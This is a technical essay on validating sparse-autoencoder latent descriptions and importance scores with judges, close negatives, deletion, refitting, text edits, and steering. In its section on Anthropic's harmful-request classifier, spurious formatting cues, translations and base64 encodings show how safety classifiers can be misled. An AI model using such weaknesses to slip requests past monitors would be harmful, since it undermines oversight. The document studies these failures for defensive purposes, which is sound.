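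## Checking the descriptions attached to features

Most people who read an explanation read only the descriptions of the latents, so a correct importance score still misleads them if the description is wrong.

The more latents an explanation names, the more likely it is to include a wrong description. Suppose an explanation names five latents, and each description independently has a 0.7 probability of being correct. The probability that all five are correct is $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. On average 3.5 of the descriptions are correct, but the reader doesn't know which. For a 0.9 probability that all five are correct, each would need a probability of about 0.98.

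Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the same language model usually writes all the descriptions and may repeat the same kind of mistake. If the five descriptions were always right or wrong together, the probability that all five are right would be 0.7. If the errors tended to fall on different latents, it could be lower than the 0.17 calculated under independence.

### How a description is written

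EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a widely used method for describing latents in 2024. The researcher runs the language model and the SAE over a large body of text and records where each latent fires. The researcher then picks some activating passages for one latent, marks the tokens on which it fires and asks a language model what they have in common. In one example, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", so a good description would be "idioms".

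Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also use passages that do not activate the latent. They give the language model ten random passages of each kind and ask for the most specific property that only the activating ones share.

Giving more information to the model that writes the descriptions doesn't necessarily improve them. EleutherAI tried adding the strength of each activation, the words whose logits the latent raises, and instructions to reason step by step. Scores hardly improved, and the descriptions often became vaguer because the model focused on irrelevant details.

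### Precision and recall

A description implies a prediction, that the latent fires on texts that fit the words and stays silent on the rest. To test it, researchers give a second language model, the judge, the description and some new texts without their activations. The judge picks the texts on which the latent should fire. If $A$ is the set of texts on which it does fire and $D$ is the set the judge picks, then

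$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A\cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A\cap D|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A\cap D|}{|A|+|D|}.$$

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" matches every activating text, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is low because it also matches phrases like "bus stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but misses every case with "won't".

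Some papers swap precision and recall. Jiang and colleagues, for example, treat the latent as the classifier and the judge's answers as the truth, which leaves F1 the same. When absorption makes a latent for words starting with S miss "short", it lowers recall in their terms but lowers the description's precision in the terms used here. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) concerns the same kind of miss, because a list of activating examples doesn't show how often the latent fails to activate on similar text.

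EleutherAI's main test, detection, uses 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the latent's activation distribution, and 20 random passages that don't activate it. A second test, fuzzing, uses only activating passages with some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. The average of the two scores correlated at 0.61 with an older method in which a model predicts the activation on every token. But in fuzzing the judge almost always missed wrong marks, even though they were on random tokens, so a good fuzzing score is weak evidence that a description identifies the right part of a text.

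A detection score can be high even when precision is low, if the latent rarely fires. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge picks 90% of the activating passages and 5% of the silent ones. In a test like EleutherAI's, the judge would wrongly pick one of the 20 silent passages and have a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. Across all 10,000 passages, however, it would pick 90 activating passages and 495 silent ones, for a precision of about 15%.

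### Why descriptions go wrong

The language model that writes the description is often given only the passages that activate the latent most strongly. EleutherAI compared this method with sampling passages from the latent's whole activation range in GPT-2. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were narrower and scored worse. The test passages also came from the whole range, which favours the wider sample, but a classifier's inputs come from the whole range too.

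A latent's weak activations can also mean something different from its strong ones. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature the latent seems to represent, particularly in smaller dictionaries. This matters a lot for a classifier that sums and binarises activations, like Gallifant and colleagues', because a few weak activations can make a latent count as fully on even if its description comes only from passages where it activated strongly.

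Some latents have several meanings. If a latent fires on both film praise and advertising, and all its strongest examples are adverts, the description will mention only adverts. A description can also be too broad, covering everything the latent responds to and much else.

Random passages that don't activate a latent rarely expose an overly broad description. In the earlier example, "the word 'stop'" would look almost perfect because few of these passages contain the word. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. For the "stop" latent, a close negative might be "please stop at the corner". Their tests showed that existing methods tend to produce descriptions that are too broad and ignore multiple meanings. They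 improved the descriptions by splitting each one into components and refining it over several rounds with a tree-based method. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with SAGE, an agent that writes several candidate descriptions for a latent and tests each one.

A description can also name a concept when the latent only responds to words associated with it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that seemed to represent reasoning because they fired more on reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens associated with each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 configurations, this made between 45% and 90% of the latents fire. Random negatives would probably not reveal this error either, because ordinary text seldom contains these tokens as densely.

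*Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that existing methods are also biased towards frequent linguistic patterns, although the meaning behind them matters more for steering. It therefore builds each description from a fixed vocabulary, using mutual information to choose words that capture the latent's meaning.

### Accuracy on whole documents

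Jiang and colleagues' toolkit uses max-pooled latents to search and compare documents, so their tests of latent descriptions are close to what a stacked classifier needs. Most of their work uses an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on Llama 3.3 70B's activations on chat conversations. They tested the descriptions on 1,000 documents from each of three sources: a general text collection, biology abstracts and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. For each source, they sampled 100 latents that fired on more than 10% of the documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each document matched a latent's description, using the description alone, and they computed the F1 score of these judgments against the documents on which the latent had fired.

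Descriptions written from chat data had similar F1 distributions on all three sources, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are fairly robust to a change of domain. When they wrote new descriptions for each source, the 70B model's latents had a clearly higher median F1 than an 8B model's on the GPT-5 replies, but not on the other two. A larger model therefore seems to help mainly on text similar to the SAE's training data.

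These F1 scores warrant caution. F1 depends on how often a latent fires, so even a useless description can score well if the latent fires often. If a latent fires on half the documents, a description vague enough to fit all of them has an F1 of 0.67. The test also left out latents that fire on 10% of documents or fewer, though a rare latent can decide a classifier's prediction.

The toolkit's search results are less reassuring. To find documents with a given property, the toolkit chooses latents whose descriptions match the query and ranks documents by those latents' activations. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for three searches of chat prompts. The comparison method uses ordinary text embeddings and example phrases written by a language model.

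| Property searched for | Description of the top latent | Score with latents | Score with comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a summary | "The user is requesting text summarization" | 0.902 | 0.403 |
| Asks for something funny | "Discussion or requests for humorous content" | 0.443 | 0.860 |
| Asks for a fictional story | "The user is requesting creative generation or writing from the assistant" | 0.110 | 0.719 |

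The team picked these extreme cases for their large gains and losses. Several latents can contribute to each ranking, so a low score may not be due to the top latent's description. But all three descriptions look suitable, and a reader couldn't tell from their wording that the third search would fail so badly.

Search also improved when the team rewrote the descriptions using text similar to the documents being searched. This qualifies the finding that descriptions transfer well between domains and is a good reason to check them on the classifier's own data.

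Descriptions can also be too similar to tell latents apart. The top three latents for a search about repetitive output had the descriptions "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", "Model is stuck in a repetitive loop or failing to generate coherent text" and "Model is stuck in a repetitive generation loop". If a classifier gave these latents weights of opposite signs, the explanation would seem contradictory.

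### Describing inputs or outputs

Most descriptions of a latent cover only the texts it responds to, and not how it changes the language model's output. For example, EleutherAI found a latent in the language model Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. Its effect on the output is much clearer, because it raises the logits of "her", "she" and "herself".

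To find such effects, EleutherAI multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. The product $W_U\mathbf{d}_i$ has one entry per vocabulary token, and the largest entries show which tokens the latent promotes most. The calculation skips the layers in between, so it measures only the latent's direct effect.

The detection test can't fairly score a description such as "promotes female pronouns". The judge would have to predict where the language model is about to favour such a pronoun, which depends on the model as well as the text. EleutherAI therefore recommends causal tests for such descriptions.

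The description a reader needs depends on what the importance score is meant to explain. The stacked classifier uses only the latent's activation, so a description of the texts that activate the latent is the right kind for explaining it. Explaining the language model also requires knowing what the latent does to the output. The sentence "the model called this review positive because of its exclamation marks" combines a description of the latent's inputs with a claim about its effect on the output, and a detection test supports only the description.

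### Describing a latent from its direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to describe latents without seeing any activating text. They add the latent's direction to the activations of a short, fixed prompt that asks for a description. If $\mathbf{h}$ is one of these activations, it becomes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|},$$

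where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the prompt's activations at the positions they edit, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. The later layers then generate the description. Only these layers and the parts that produce the output change during training, so the direction keeps its original meaning.

The training descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of many SAEs' latents. Meng and colleagues found that these varied substantially in reliability, so they used a language model to keep only descriptions that were specific, fitted their examples consistently and belonged to latents with a coherent pattern. Descriptions taken straight from such a site for a stacked classifier have not been filtered this way.

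A judge compared each generated description with the one on Neuronpedia and decided whether they agreed. There were three test sets. The first held 1,000 latents that passed the same filter as the training data. The other two used a stricter filter, with 1,000 latents from across the SAE in one and 200 with low index numbers, which the SAE's training prioritises, in the other. The table shows agreement for Gemma 3 models after training on 12,000 descriptions.

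| Model and layer | Same filter | Stricter filter | Stricter filter, low index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 7 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| 4B, layer 9 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| 27B, layer 16 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 27B, layer 53 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

With 48,000 training descriptions, agreement for the 27B model at layer 16 was 52.3%, 56.1% and 80.5% on the three sets of latents. Without training, agreement for the same model was below 3% on every set. Agreement was generally higher for larger models and earlier layers, although each row involves a different SAE and a single training run.

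Meng and colleagues point out that these percentages measure agreement, not correctness. For latent 14949, Neuronpedia's description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever". The model's description looks more precise, because the token that activates the latent most strongly is consistently "forever", but a strict judge might still count the pair as a disagreement. The two descriptions can also agree and both be wrong, because the model was trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions and may have learned their errors.

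The method also doesn't solve the problem of describing a latent's effects on the output. The model was trained on descriptions based on activating texts, so it learned to produce more descriptions of that kind, even though it works from the latent's direction, which is what the later layers receive.

### Rescoring descriptions for a stacked classifier

Published scores usually measure how well a description predicts a feature's activations on general text. To help explain a stacked classifier, a description needs to predict the pooled values that the classifier receives on its own data. The following procedure tests whether it does.

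1. Start with the latents that have the highest global scores. To explain a single prediction, start with the latents that contributed most to it.
2. Pool the activations exactly as the classifier does, then divide the texts into bands by pooled value, with a separate band for zero.
3. Sample texts at random from each band. Separately, collect close negatives with the same class label as the activating texts.
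4. Ask a judge which texts fit the description, without showing it the activations or class labels. Repeat this with another latent's description as a control.
5. Compute precision and recall from the random samples, weighting each band by its share of the data. Report the judge's mistakes on close negatives separately.
6. If a description does badly, rewrite it using half of the texts and score the new version on the other half.

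Close negatives should have the same class label as the activating examples. For example, a latent that detects exclamation marks may fire mostly on positive reviews. The description "positive reviews" would then score well against random negatives, even though it names the class instead of the feature. The control is useful because results also depend on the judge. EleutherAI found that larger judges generally gave the same description a higher score.

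For example, if the researcher has the judge read all 1,000 reviews to check the exclamation latent from the invented review classifier, no weighting is necessary.

| Max-pooled activation | Reviews | Average activation | Reviews that fit "exclamation marks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 100 | 3.0 | 96 |
| From 1 to 2 | 80 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Above 0 but below 1 | 160 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0 | 660 | 0 | 49 |

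The judge picks 245 reviews, and the latent fires on 196 of them, so precision is 0.80. The latent fires on 340 reviews in total, so recall is 0.58. If the classifier treats the latent as on whenever it fires, the description explains 58% of the "on" values. If the latent counts as on only when its activation is at least 1, the description explains 156 out of 180, or 87%.

A classifier that uses continuous values gives strong activations more influence, so the researcher should weight recall by activation. If the reviews that fit the description have their band's average activation, they account for 398 of the latent's total activation of 500, or 80%. The description's accuracy therefore depends on how the classifier encodes its inputs.

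The latent is also silent on 49 reviews that contain exclamation marks, which causes a different error. When the baseline is the average review, the silent latent contributes −0.4 to each of them, so a reader would conclude that a lack of exclamation marks counted against reviews that contain them.

The 120 weakly activating reviews that don't fit the description are worth reading. If many of them contain words in capital letters, "emphatic typing" might be a better description. Jiang and colleagues made a larger correction when they studied how chat models play characters. They used their own data to rewrite one latent's description, changing it from "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena" to objects and settings with human qualities. They then generated 185 role-play prompts and confirmed that newer OpenAI models personify objects more often.

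The number of texts limits how precise these scores can be. With 100 randomly sampled activating texts, a measured recall of 0.7 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Xiong and colleagues checked one RAGLens description on only 24 cases and found a correlation of 0.67.

Checking the most important latents first keeps the work manageable. Checking 20 latents on 1,000 reviews takes 20,000 judgements, while checking all 32,768 latents in Xie and Al-Moubayed's SAE would take almost 33 million. If a latent still has no accurate description after rewriting, the explanation can instead include a few texts that activate it, taken from different bands.

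## Testing the scores against the classifier

An importance score implies a prediction about how the classifier's output will respond when a latent changes. Researchers can test the prediction by changing the latent, or the text that activates it, and measuring the output. The three common tests measure different things.

| Test | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Sets the latent to zero in the classifier's input and keeps the weights | Does the output move as far as the score implies? |
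| Refitting | Sets the latent to zero in all the data and trains the classifier again | Do other latents carry the same information? |
| Text edit | Adds or removes the concept named in the description, then runs the new text through the language model, SAE and classifier | Does the named concept produce the effect? |

### Deletion and refitting

On a logistic regression, the effect of deleting a feature has to match its score, so a mismatch means there is a coding error or the deletion and the score use different baselines. Deletion is a stronger test of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients when the classifier is a neural network or a set of trees.

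Refitting can give the opposite answer to deletion. Suppose a classifier separates news reports from other texts using one latent for opening quotation marks and one for closing quotation marks. Both have a pooled value of 1 if the text contains quotation marks and 0 if it doesn't. Of 1,000 texts, 400 contain quotation marks, and 360 of those are news. Of the other 600, only 30 are news. With a weak L2 penalty, the classifier learns roughly

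$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.94 + 2.57\,z_{\text{open}} + 2.57\,z_{\text{close}} .$$

| Version of the classifier | Log-odds of news, given quotation marks | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +2.20 | 930 |
| Opening latent deleted | −0.37 | 610 |
| Opening latent deleted, classifier refitted | +2.20 | 930 |

Deleting the opening latent changes the log-odds by 2.57, exactly the latent's score from a baseline of zero, and makes the classifier get 320 more answers wrong. Refitting the classifier without that latent doubles the closing latent's weight to 5.14 and corrects all 320. The original classifier depended on the opening latent, but the closing latent carried the same information. Someone who ran only the refitting test would wrongly conclude that the original classifier hadn't used the opening latent.

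An L1 penalty may have given the closing latent a weight of zero, in which case refitting would bring in a latent that the original classifier ignored. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) recommends masking such inputs before refitting. In the example, this leaves the classifier with no inputs, and accuracy stays at 61%.

In their own experiments, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but one trained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy therefore came from inputs unlike anything in its training data.

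Deletion can also make a bad ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues built artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information about the class, then ranked the other 12 as most important. Deleting those 12 without refitting the classifier lowered accuracy quickly, as if the ranking were correct. This is probably because all 16 inputs shared some noise and the classifier used the uninformative ones to cancel it, like the suppressors discussed earlier. When they refitted the classifier, accuracy held until they deleted the informative inputs too.

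In the image experiments, classifiers retrained after removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest performed no worse than those retrained after removing random pixels. I don't think this proves that Integrated Gradients misdescribes the original classifier, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new classifier can learn from pixels that the old one barely used.

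Unusual inputs are a smaller problem for latents than for pixels, since most latents are zero on most texts. But deleting one of two correlated latents has the same drawback as interventional Shapley values, because it creates combinations that hardly ever occur, such as quotation marks that open and never close. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes the same objection to tests that shuffle one input at a time. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacements, including one based on knockoffs.

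*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a real case in which the two tests differ less. The team trained a classifier to predict profession from a small language model's activations, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They inspected the 67 latents most involved in the classifier's predictions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those 55 in the language model.

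| Accuracy on biographies balanced by gender | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 latents ablated, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |

The gender column is more informative. Retraining used the same biographies, where gender was still a perfect predictor, yet the classifier did not rely on it again. So the remaining latents probably carried little information about gender that the classifier could easily use.

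### Editing the text

A text edit can test a latent's description because the editor works from the description alone. Deletion and refitting would give the same results with a different description or none, so they can't test it. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the text-edit test on classifiers that separate human-written from AI-written text. The classifiers are L1 logistic regressions on max-pooled latents from four layers of Gemma-2-2B.

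The team sampled 500 human and 500 AI texts from a mixed collection, and another 500 of each from a collection of peer reviews. For up to 50 active latents per text, they gave a language model the latent's description and asked it to rewrite the text without that feature, changing nothing else. For each latent, they then compared the average change in log-odds from rewriting the text with the average change from deleting the latent.

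The table covers classifiers restricted to latents whose descriptions predicted their activations well. Shifts are in units of a latent's typical activation.

| Texts | What the team fine-tuned | Shift in target latent | Average shift in other latents | Same sign as deletion | Rank correlation with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Nothing | 0.38 | 0.12 | 59.9% | 0.41 |
| Mixed | SAEs | 0.37 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.54 |
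| Mixed | Language model and SAEs | 0.63 | 0.27 | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| Peer reviews | Nothing | 0.63 | 0.07 | 89.2% | 0.81 |
| Peer reviews | SAEs | 0.55 | 0.12 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews | Language model and SAEs | 0.74 | 0.14 | 99.1% | 0.80 |

On peer reviews, the test gives good evidence that the descriptions identify what changes the classifier's output. The evidence is much weaker on mixed texts, where the signs in the first row agree only slightly more often than chance. Dugan and colleagues attribute the difference to the latents. On mixed texts, many of the most frequently targeted latents detect punctuation and sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning. A weak result can therefore mean that the edit failed, and the shift in the target latent shows whether it did.

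Agreement was also higher for latents with better descriptions. In all six settings, the correlation was higher with the restriction than without it. Within one peer-review classifier, the correlation was 0.78 for the quarter of latents with the lowest description scores and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest.

A rank correlation only compares orderings, however. If every rewrite had a tenth of the effect of deletion, the correlation would still be 1. Dugan and colleagues' standard is that the two effects should be equal, but the correlations don't test this.

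Small side effects also add up across latents. In the fourth row, the average shift in other latents is only 0.07, but about 115 other latents with non-zero weights are active in a typical review. If the average covers all of them, their shifts total about 8, compared with 0.63 for the target. Many of these shifts will cancel in the log-odds, but they may not for a given text.

With a linear classifier, the analyst can measure the side effects exactly. If an edit changes the pooled activations by $\Delta z$, the log-odds change by

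$$\Delta f = w_i\,\Delta z_i + \sum_{j\ne i} w_j\,\Delta z_j ,$$

where $i$ is the target latent. Suppose someone deletes the exclamation marks from the invented review. The exclamation latent falls from 3.0 to 0, which contributes −2.4. The praise latent also falls, from 2.0 to 1.6, because "gorgeous film" now sounds less enthusiastic, and this contributes −0.36. The total is −2.76, and reporting it as the effect of the exclamation latent would overstate that effect by 15%.

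Sometimes no edit can isolate a feature. *UNMASK* (2026), which edits texts to verify shortcuts in text classifiers, targeted a feature for pairs of sentences that contrast extreme words such as "always" and "never". The edit also removed three other features that occurred with it, so any change in the classifier's output could be attributed only to the four features together.

Removing a concept also can't reveal that a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues imagine a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If its description is simply "Tom", removing every "Tom" will stop the latent from firing, and the description will pass the test. Adding "Tom" to sentences without "Hello" would expose the error, because the latent would not fire. The team had language models turn some descriptions into exact search patterns, and about half of those descriptions were too broad to some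 degree.

The most demanding text edits test both whether a latent activates without reasoning and whether it stays inactive when reasoning is present. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied these edits to 248 supposed reasoning latents that had not responded to a few inserted tokens. A language model guessed what pattern each latent detected, then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning to remove the pattern. To count as a counterexample, text without reasoning had to bring the latent above half its maximum activation, and a paraphrase had to bring it below 5%.

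None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down", or to academic phrases such as "We are given". The test is strict because the search could run for ten rounds and needed only three examples of each kind to stop early. A latent can fail it and still track reasoning in most ordinary text, but a classifier that gives such a latent a high score may be relying on particular phrases.

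### Anthropic's classifier for harmful requests

The stacked classifier that treated academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness shows what refitting can miss. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the work as preliminary in October 2024. They trained an L1 logistic regression on latents from a middle layer to recognise requests about biological weapons, and an L2 logistic regression on raw activations for comparison. They trained both on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic datasets and one called "human".

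To see what the classifier relied on, the researchers examined the prompts that activated its most important latents. The formatting latent was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in each of the first three synthetic collections, and a large majority of its activity there was on harmless prompts. The training prompts came from the same distribution as the first collection, so the latent's coefficient reflected a real correlation in the training data.

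The team then set the formatting latent to zero and refitted the classifier. Performance fell on the first three collections but not on the other two synthetic ones, and it stayed about the same on the "human" collection. The fall means that the remaining latents could not fully replace the formatting latent, so it was important by the standard of the refitting test.

The latent still didn't belong in a safety classifier, because it added information about how the synthetic prompts had been written. The refitting test can't distinguish this from information about danger when the test data have the same flaw as the training data. A better clue was that performance on the "human" collection didn't drop. The flaw in the training data presumably explains why text chosen to trigger the latent also misled the classifier on raw activations.

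#### New languages and formats

The third synthetic collection contained the prompts from the second, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. On this collection, the classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations had an AUC of 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence that classifiers on latents may perform better on unfamiliar formats.

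Later work gives little support to that hope. Kantamneni and colleagues criticise the pooling of the raw activations and point out that the result came from a single task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the reverse on a related task, detecting harmful intent in requests from new sources and with new kinds of disguise. A linear classifier on raw activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on these requests. Classifiers on about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the new ones.

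The latents helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best predictors seemed to be a latent for question marks, and the team found that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the classifiers. This removal probably helped the classifier on raw activations too.

#### Trees and the reconstruction error

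Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees. Trees trained on latents did better than trees trained on raw activations but worse than logistic regression. One simplified tree used just three latents, with thresholds so close to zero that each split depended only on whether a latent fired. Such a tree is easy to read, and deleting a latent either changes the branch a prompt follows or has no effect.

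Refitting can establish only a limited amount, because a classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as the one trained on latents. If accuracy falls after an analyst removes a latent and refits the classifier, the other latents lack some of the removed latent's information, but the language model's activation may still contain it in the error. Where the classifier trained on latents had done worse than one trained on raw activations, adding the error classifier's prediction as an input closed the gap. That input has no description, so adding it makes the explanation less complete.

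### Testing a description in another domain

A description such as "the question is unanswerable" covers all questions, but the evidence for it usually comes from one dataset. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether latents that predict answerability in one domain also predict it in another. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, to find the best individual latents in Gemma 2. On new SQuAD questions, these latents were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a classifier on raw activations.

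The team then applied the same classifiers to four other datasets. These are the results at the later of the two layers they studied.

| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Latents chosen on SQuAD | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage lacks the answer | A few match raw activations | Fairly good |
| Equations | A variable has no value | Several do well | Good |
| Celebrities | The person is not famous | A few do fairly well | Poor |
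| BoolQ | The passage belongs to a similar question | Poor | Varies with the training sample |

Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so small changes in wording don't explain the failures. The SAE also had suitable latents. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with an accuracy above 80%, but often not one selected using SQuAD. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

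When a latent fails in this way, its score can still be faithful to the classifier, whose weights haven't changed, but its description needs correcting. For a latent that works only on SQuAD and IDK, "the passage lacks the requested fact" would fit the evidence better than "the question is unanswerable".

Before rewriting the description, though, an analyst should check whether the cut-off is the problem. Heindrich and colleagues kept the cut-off learned on SQuAD when they tested other domains. Suppose a latent's value is 2 on answerable questions and 1 on unanswerable ones, so the cut-off is 1.5. If the values are 5 and 4 in another domain, the classifier labels every question answerable and is right half the time, although the latent still separates the two kinds perfectly. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a low AUC in the new domain is better evidence against the description than low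 accuracy.

Editing the text can then show where a latent's description stops holding. After their "living room" latent failed on French texts, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages. The latent activated most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one, so its description should have mentioned English.

They also tried removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC on altered texts for two of three datasets, but only by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the altered texts had lowered it. Latents with sensible descriptions were also failing, and reading the descriptions would not have shown which ones.

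If a latent passes all these tests, a researcher can say that this classifier's output depends on it, that the other latents don't replace it, and that its description identifies what activates it in texts like those tested. These conclusions concern the classifier and its training data. Editing the text does run the language model, but the test measures only the classifier's response. In Anthropic's case, the tests did not show whether formatting instructions made the language model itself more likely to answer a harmful request.

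## Testing the scores against the language model

A score can pass every test on the classifier and still be wrong about the language model, as with the +2.0 for exclamation marks in the invented film review. To check scores against the language model, a researcher has to change latents while the model runs and see whether latents with larger scores have larger effects.

### The procedure

The researcher first turns the behaviour into a single number, such as the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" at the end of a review. The researcher also needs to check that adding praise to a review raises this number. If it doesn't, a low correlation with the importance scores isn't evidence against the scores.

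The next step is a control run, in which the model uses the SAE's reconstruction with no edit. If $m$ is the readout, the effect of latent $i$ on a text is

$$\Delta_i = m(\text{reconstruction with latent } i \text{ edited}) - m(\text{unedited reconstruction}).$$

Without the control, damage from the reconstruction error would count as an effect of the latent. The edit should also cover the tokens that the classifier reads. The test should use a random sample of latents or all of them, because the top-scoring latents have similar scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation.

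The researcher then compares scores $s_i$ with effects, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is +1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Size and direction need separate correlations:

$$\rho_{\text{size}} = \rho\big(|s_i|, |\Delta_i|\big), \qquad \rho_{\text{direction}} = \rho\big(s_i, \pm\Delta_i\big).$$

The sign in front of $\Delta_i$ is plus for upward steering and minus for ablation, because removing a latent that favours "wonderful" should lower the readout.

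In the invented review, ablating the praise latent lowered the lead of "wonderful" by 0.8, ablating the complaint latent raised it by 0.7, and ablating the exclamation latent did not change it. Reversing these signs gives effects of +0.8, −0.7 and 0. The corresponding scores are +0.9, −0.6 and +2.0. The size correlation is −0.5 because the largest score belongs to the latent with no effect. The direction correlation is +0.5 because the complaint latent ranks last in both lists. Both latents with an effect have scores with the right sign, so the direction correlation is different from the share of matching signs.

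Several scores, classifiers and kinds of edit soon add up to dozens of correlations, and at the usual threshold of $p<0.05$ about one in 20 worthless scores will pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. Under fairly mild conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones at or below 5%. Papers often report an adjusted p-value, $q$, which has to be below 0.05. Interventions don't remove the need for such a correction, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* points out, because a researcher who ablates thousands of latents will find some impressive effects by chance. Stopping an experiment once the result looks good causes a similar problem. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*,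 offers confidence intervals for intervention experiments that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results.

### GPT-2 and film reviews

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran this procedure on GPT-2 Small, using an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 7 and single-sentence film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They scored the latents with two classifiers, the logistic regression described earlier and a small neural network with 32 hidden units. The neural network classified 73.5% of reviews correctly. They tested the 116 latents that had a non-zero weight in the logistic regression and fired on at least 5% of validation reviews. They computed all scores and effects on reviews that neither classifier had trained on.

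In the main experiment, they steered each latent upwards at the last token, the one the classifiers read, in proportion to the latent's usual activation when it fires. The table gives the correlations between scores and effects, with asterisks marking those that remained significant after correction.

| Classifier | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
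| Logistic regression | Coefficient | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Length of the latent's input weights | −0.011 | Has no sign |

The paper reports that four of eight tests on the logistic regression stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Three of the four gave the same value, 0.256, because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are the same formula on a linear classifier. Counting these methods as one leaves two significant results out of four tests, which is the count given in the paper's discussion. The adjusted p-value of 0.011 doesn't change, because dropping the duplicates halves both the number of tests and the rank of the result.

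A correlation of 0.256 is weak. If scores and effects were roughly normally distributed, the latent with the larger score would have the larger effect in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. With 116 latents, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.08 to 0.42. For direction, the interval is about −0.23 to 0.13, so a small positive correlation is possible, but the study found no sign of one.

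For the neural network classifier, the methods' scores agreed with one another much better than with GPT-2's behaviour. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input, 0.62 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.80 for the two gradient methods. No method's scores correlated above 0.28 with the size of the effects in GPT-2.

Steering at every token instead of only the last one weakened the size correlations for both classifiers. None of the network's results remained significant after correction, while the coefficient's direction correlation fell only to 0.356.

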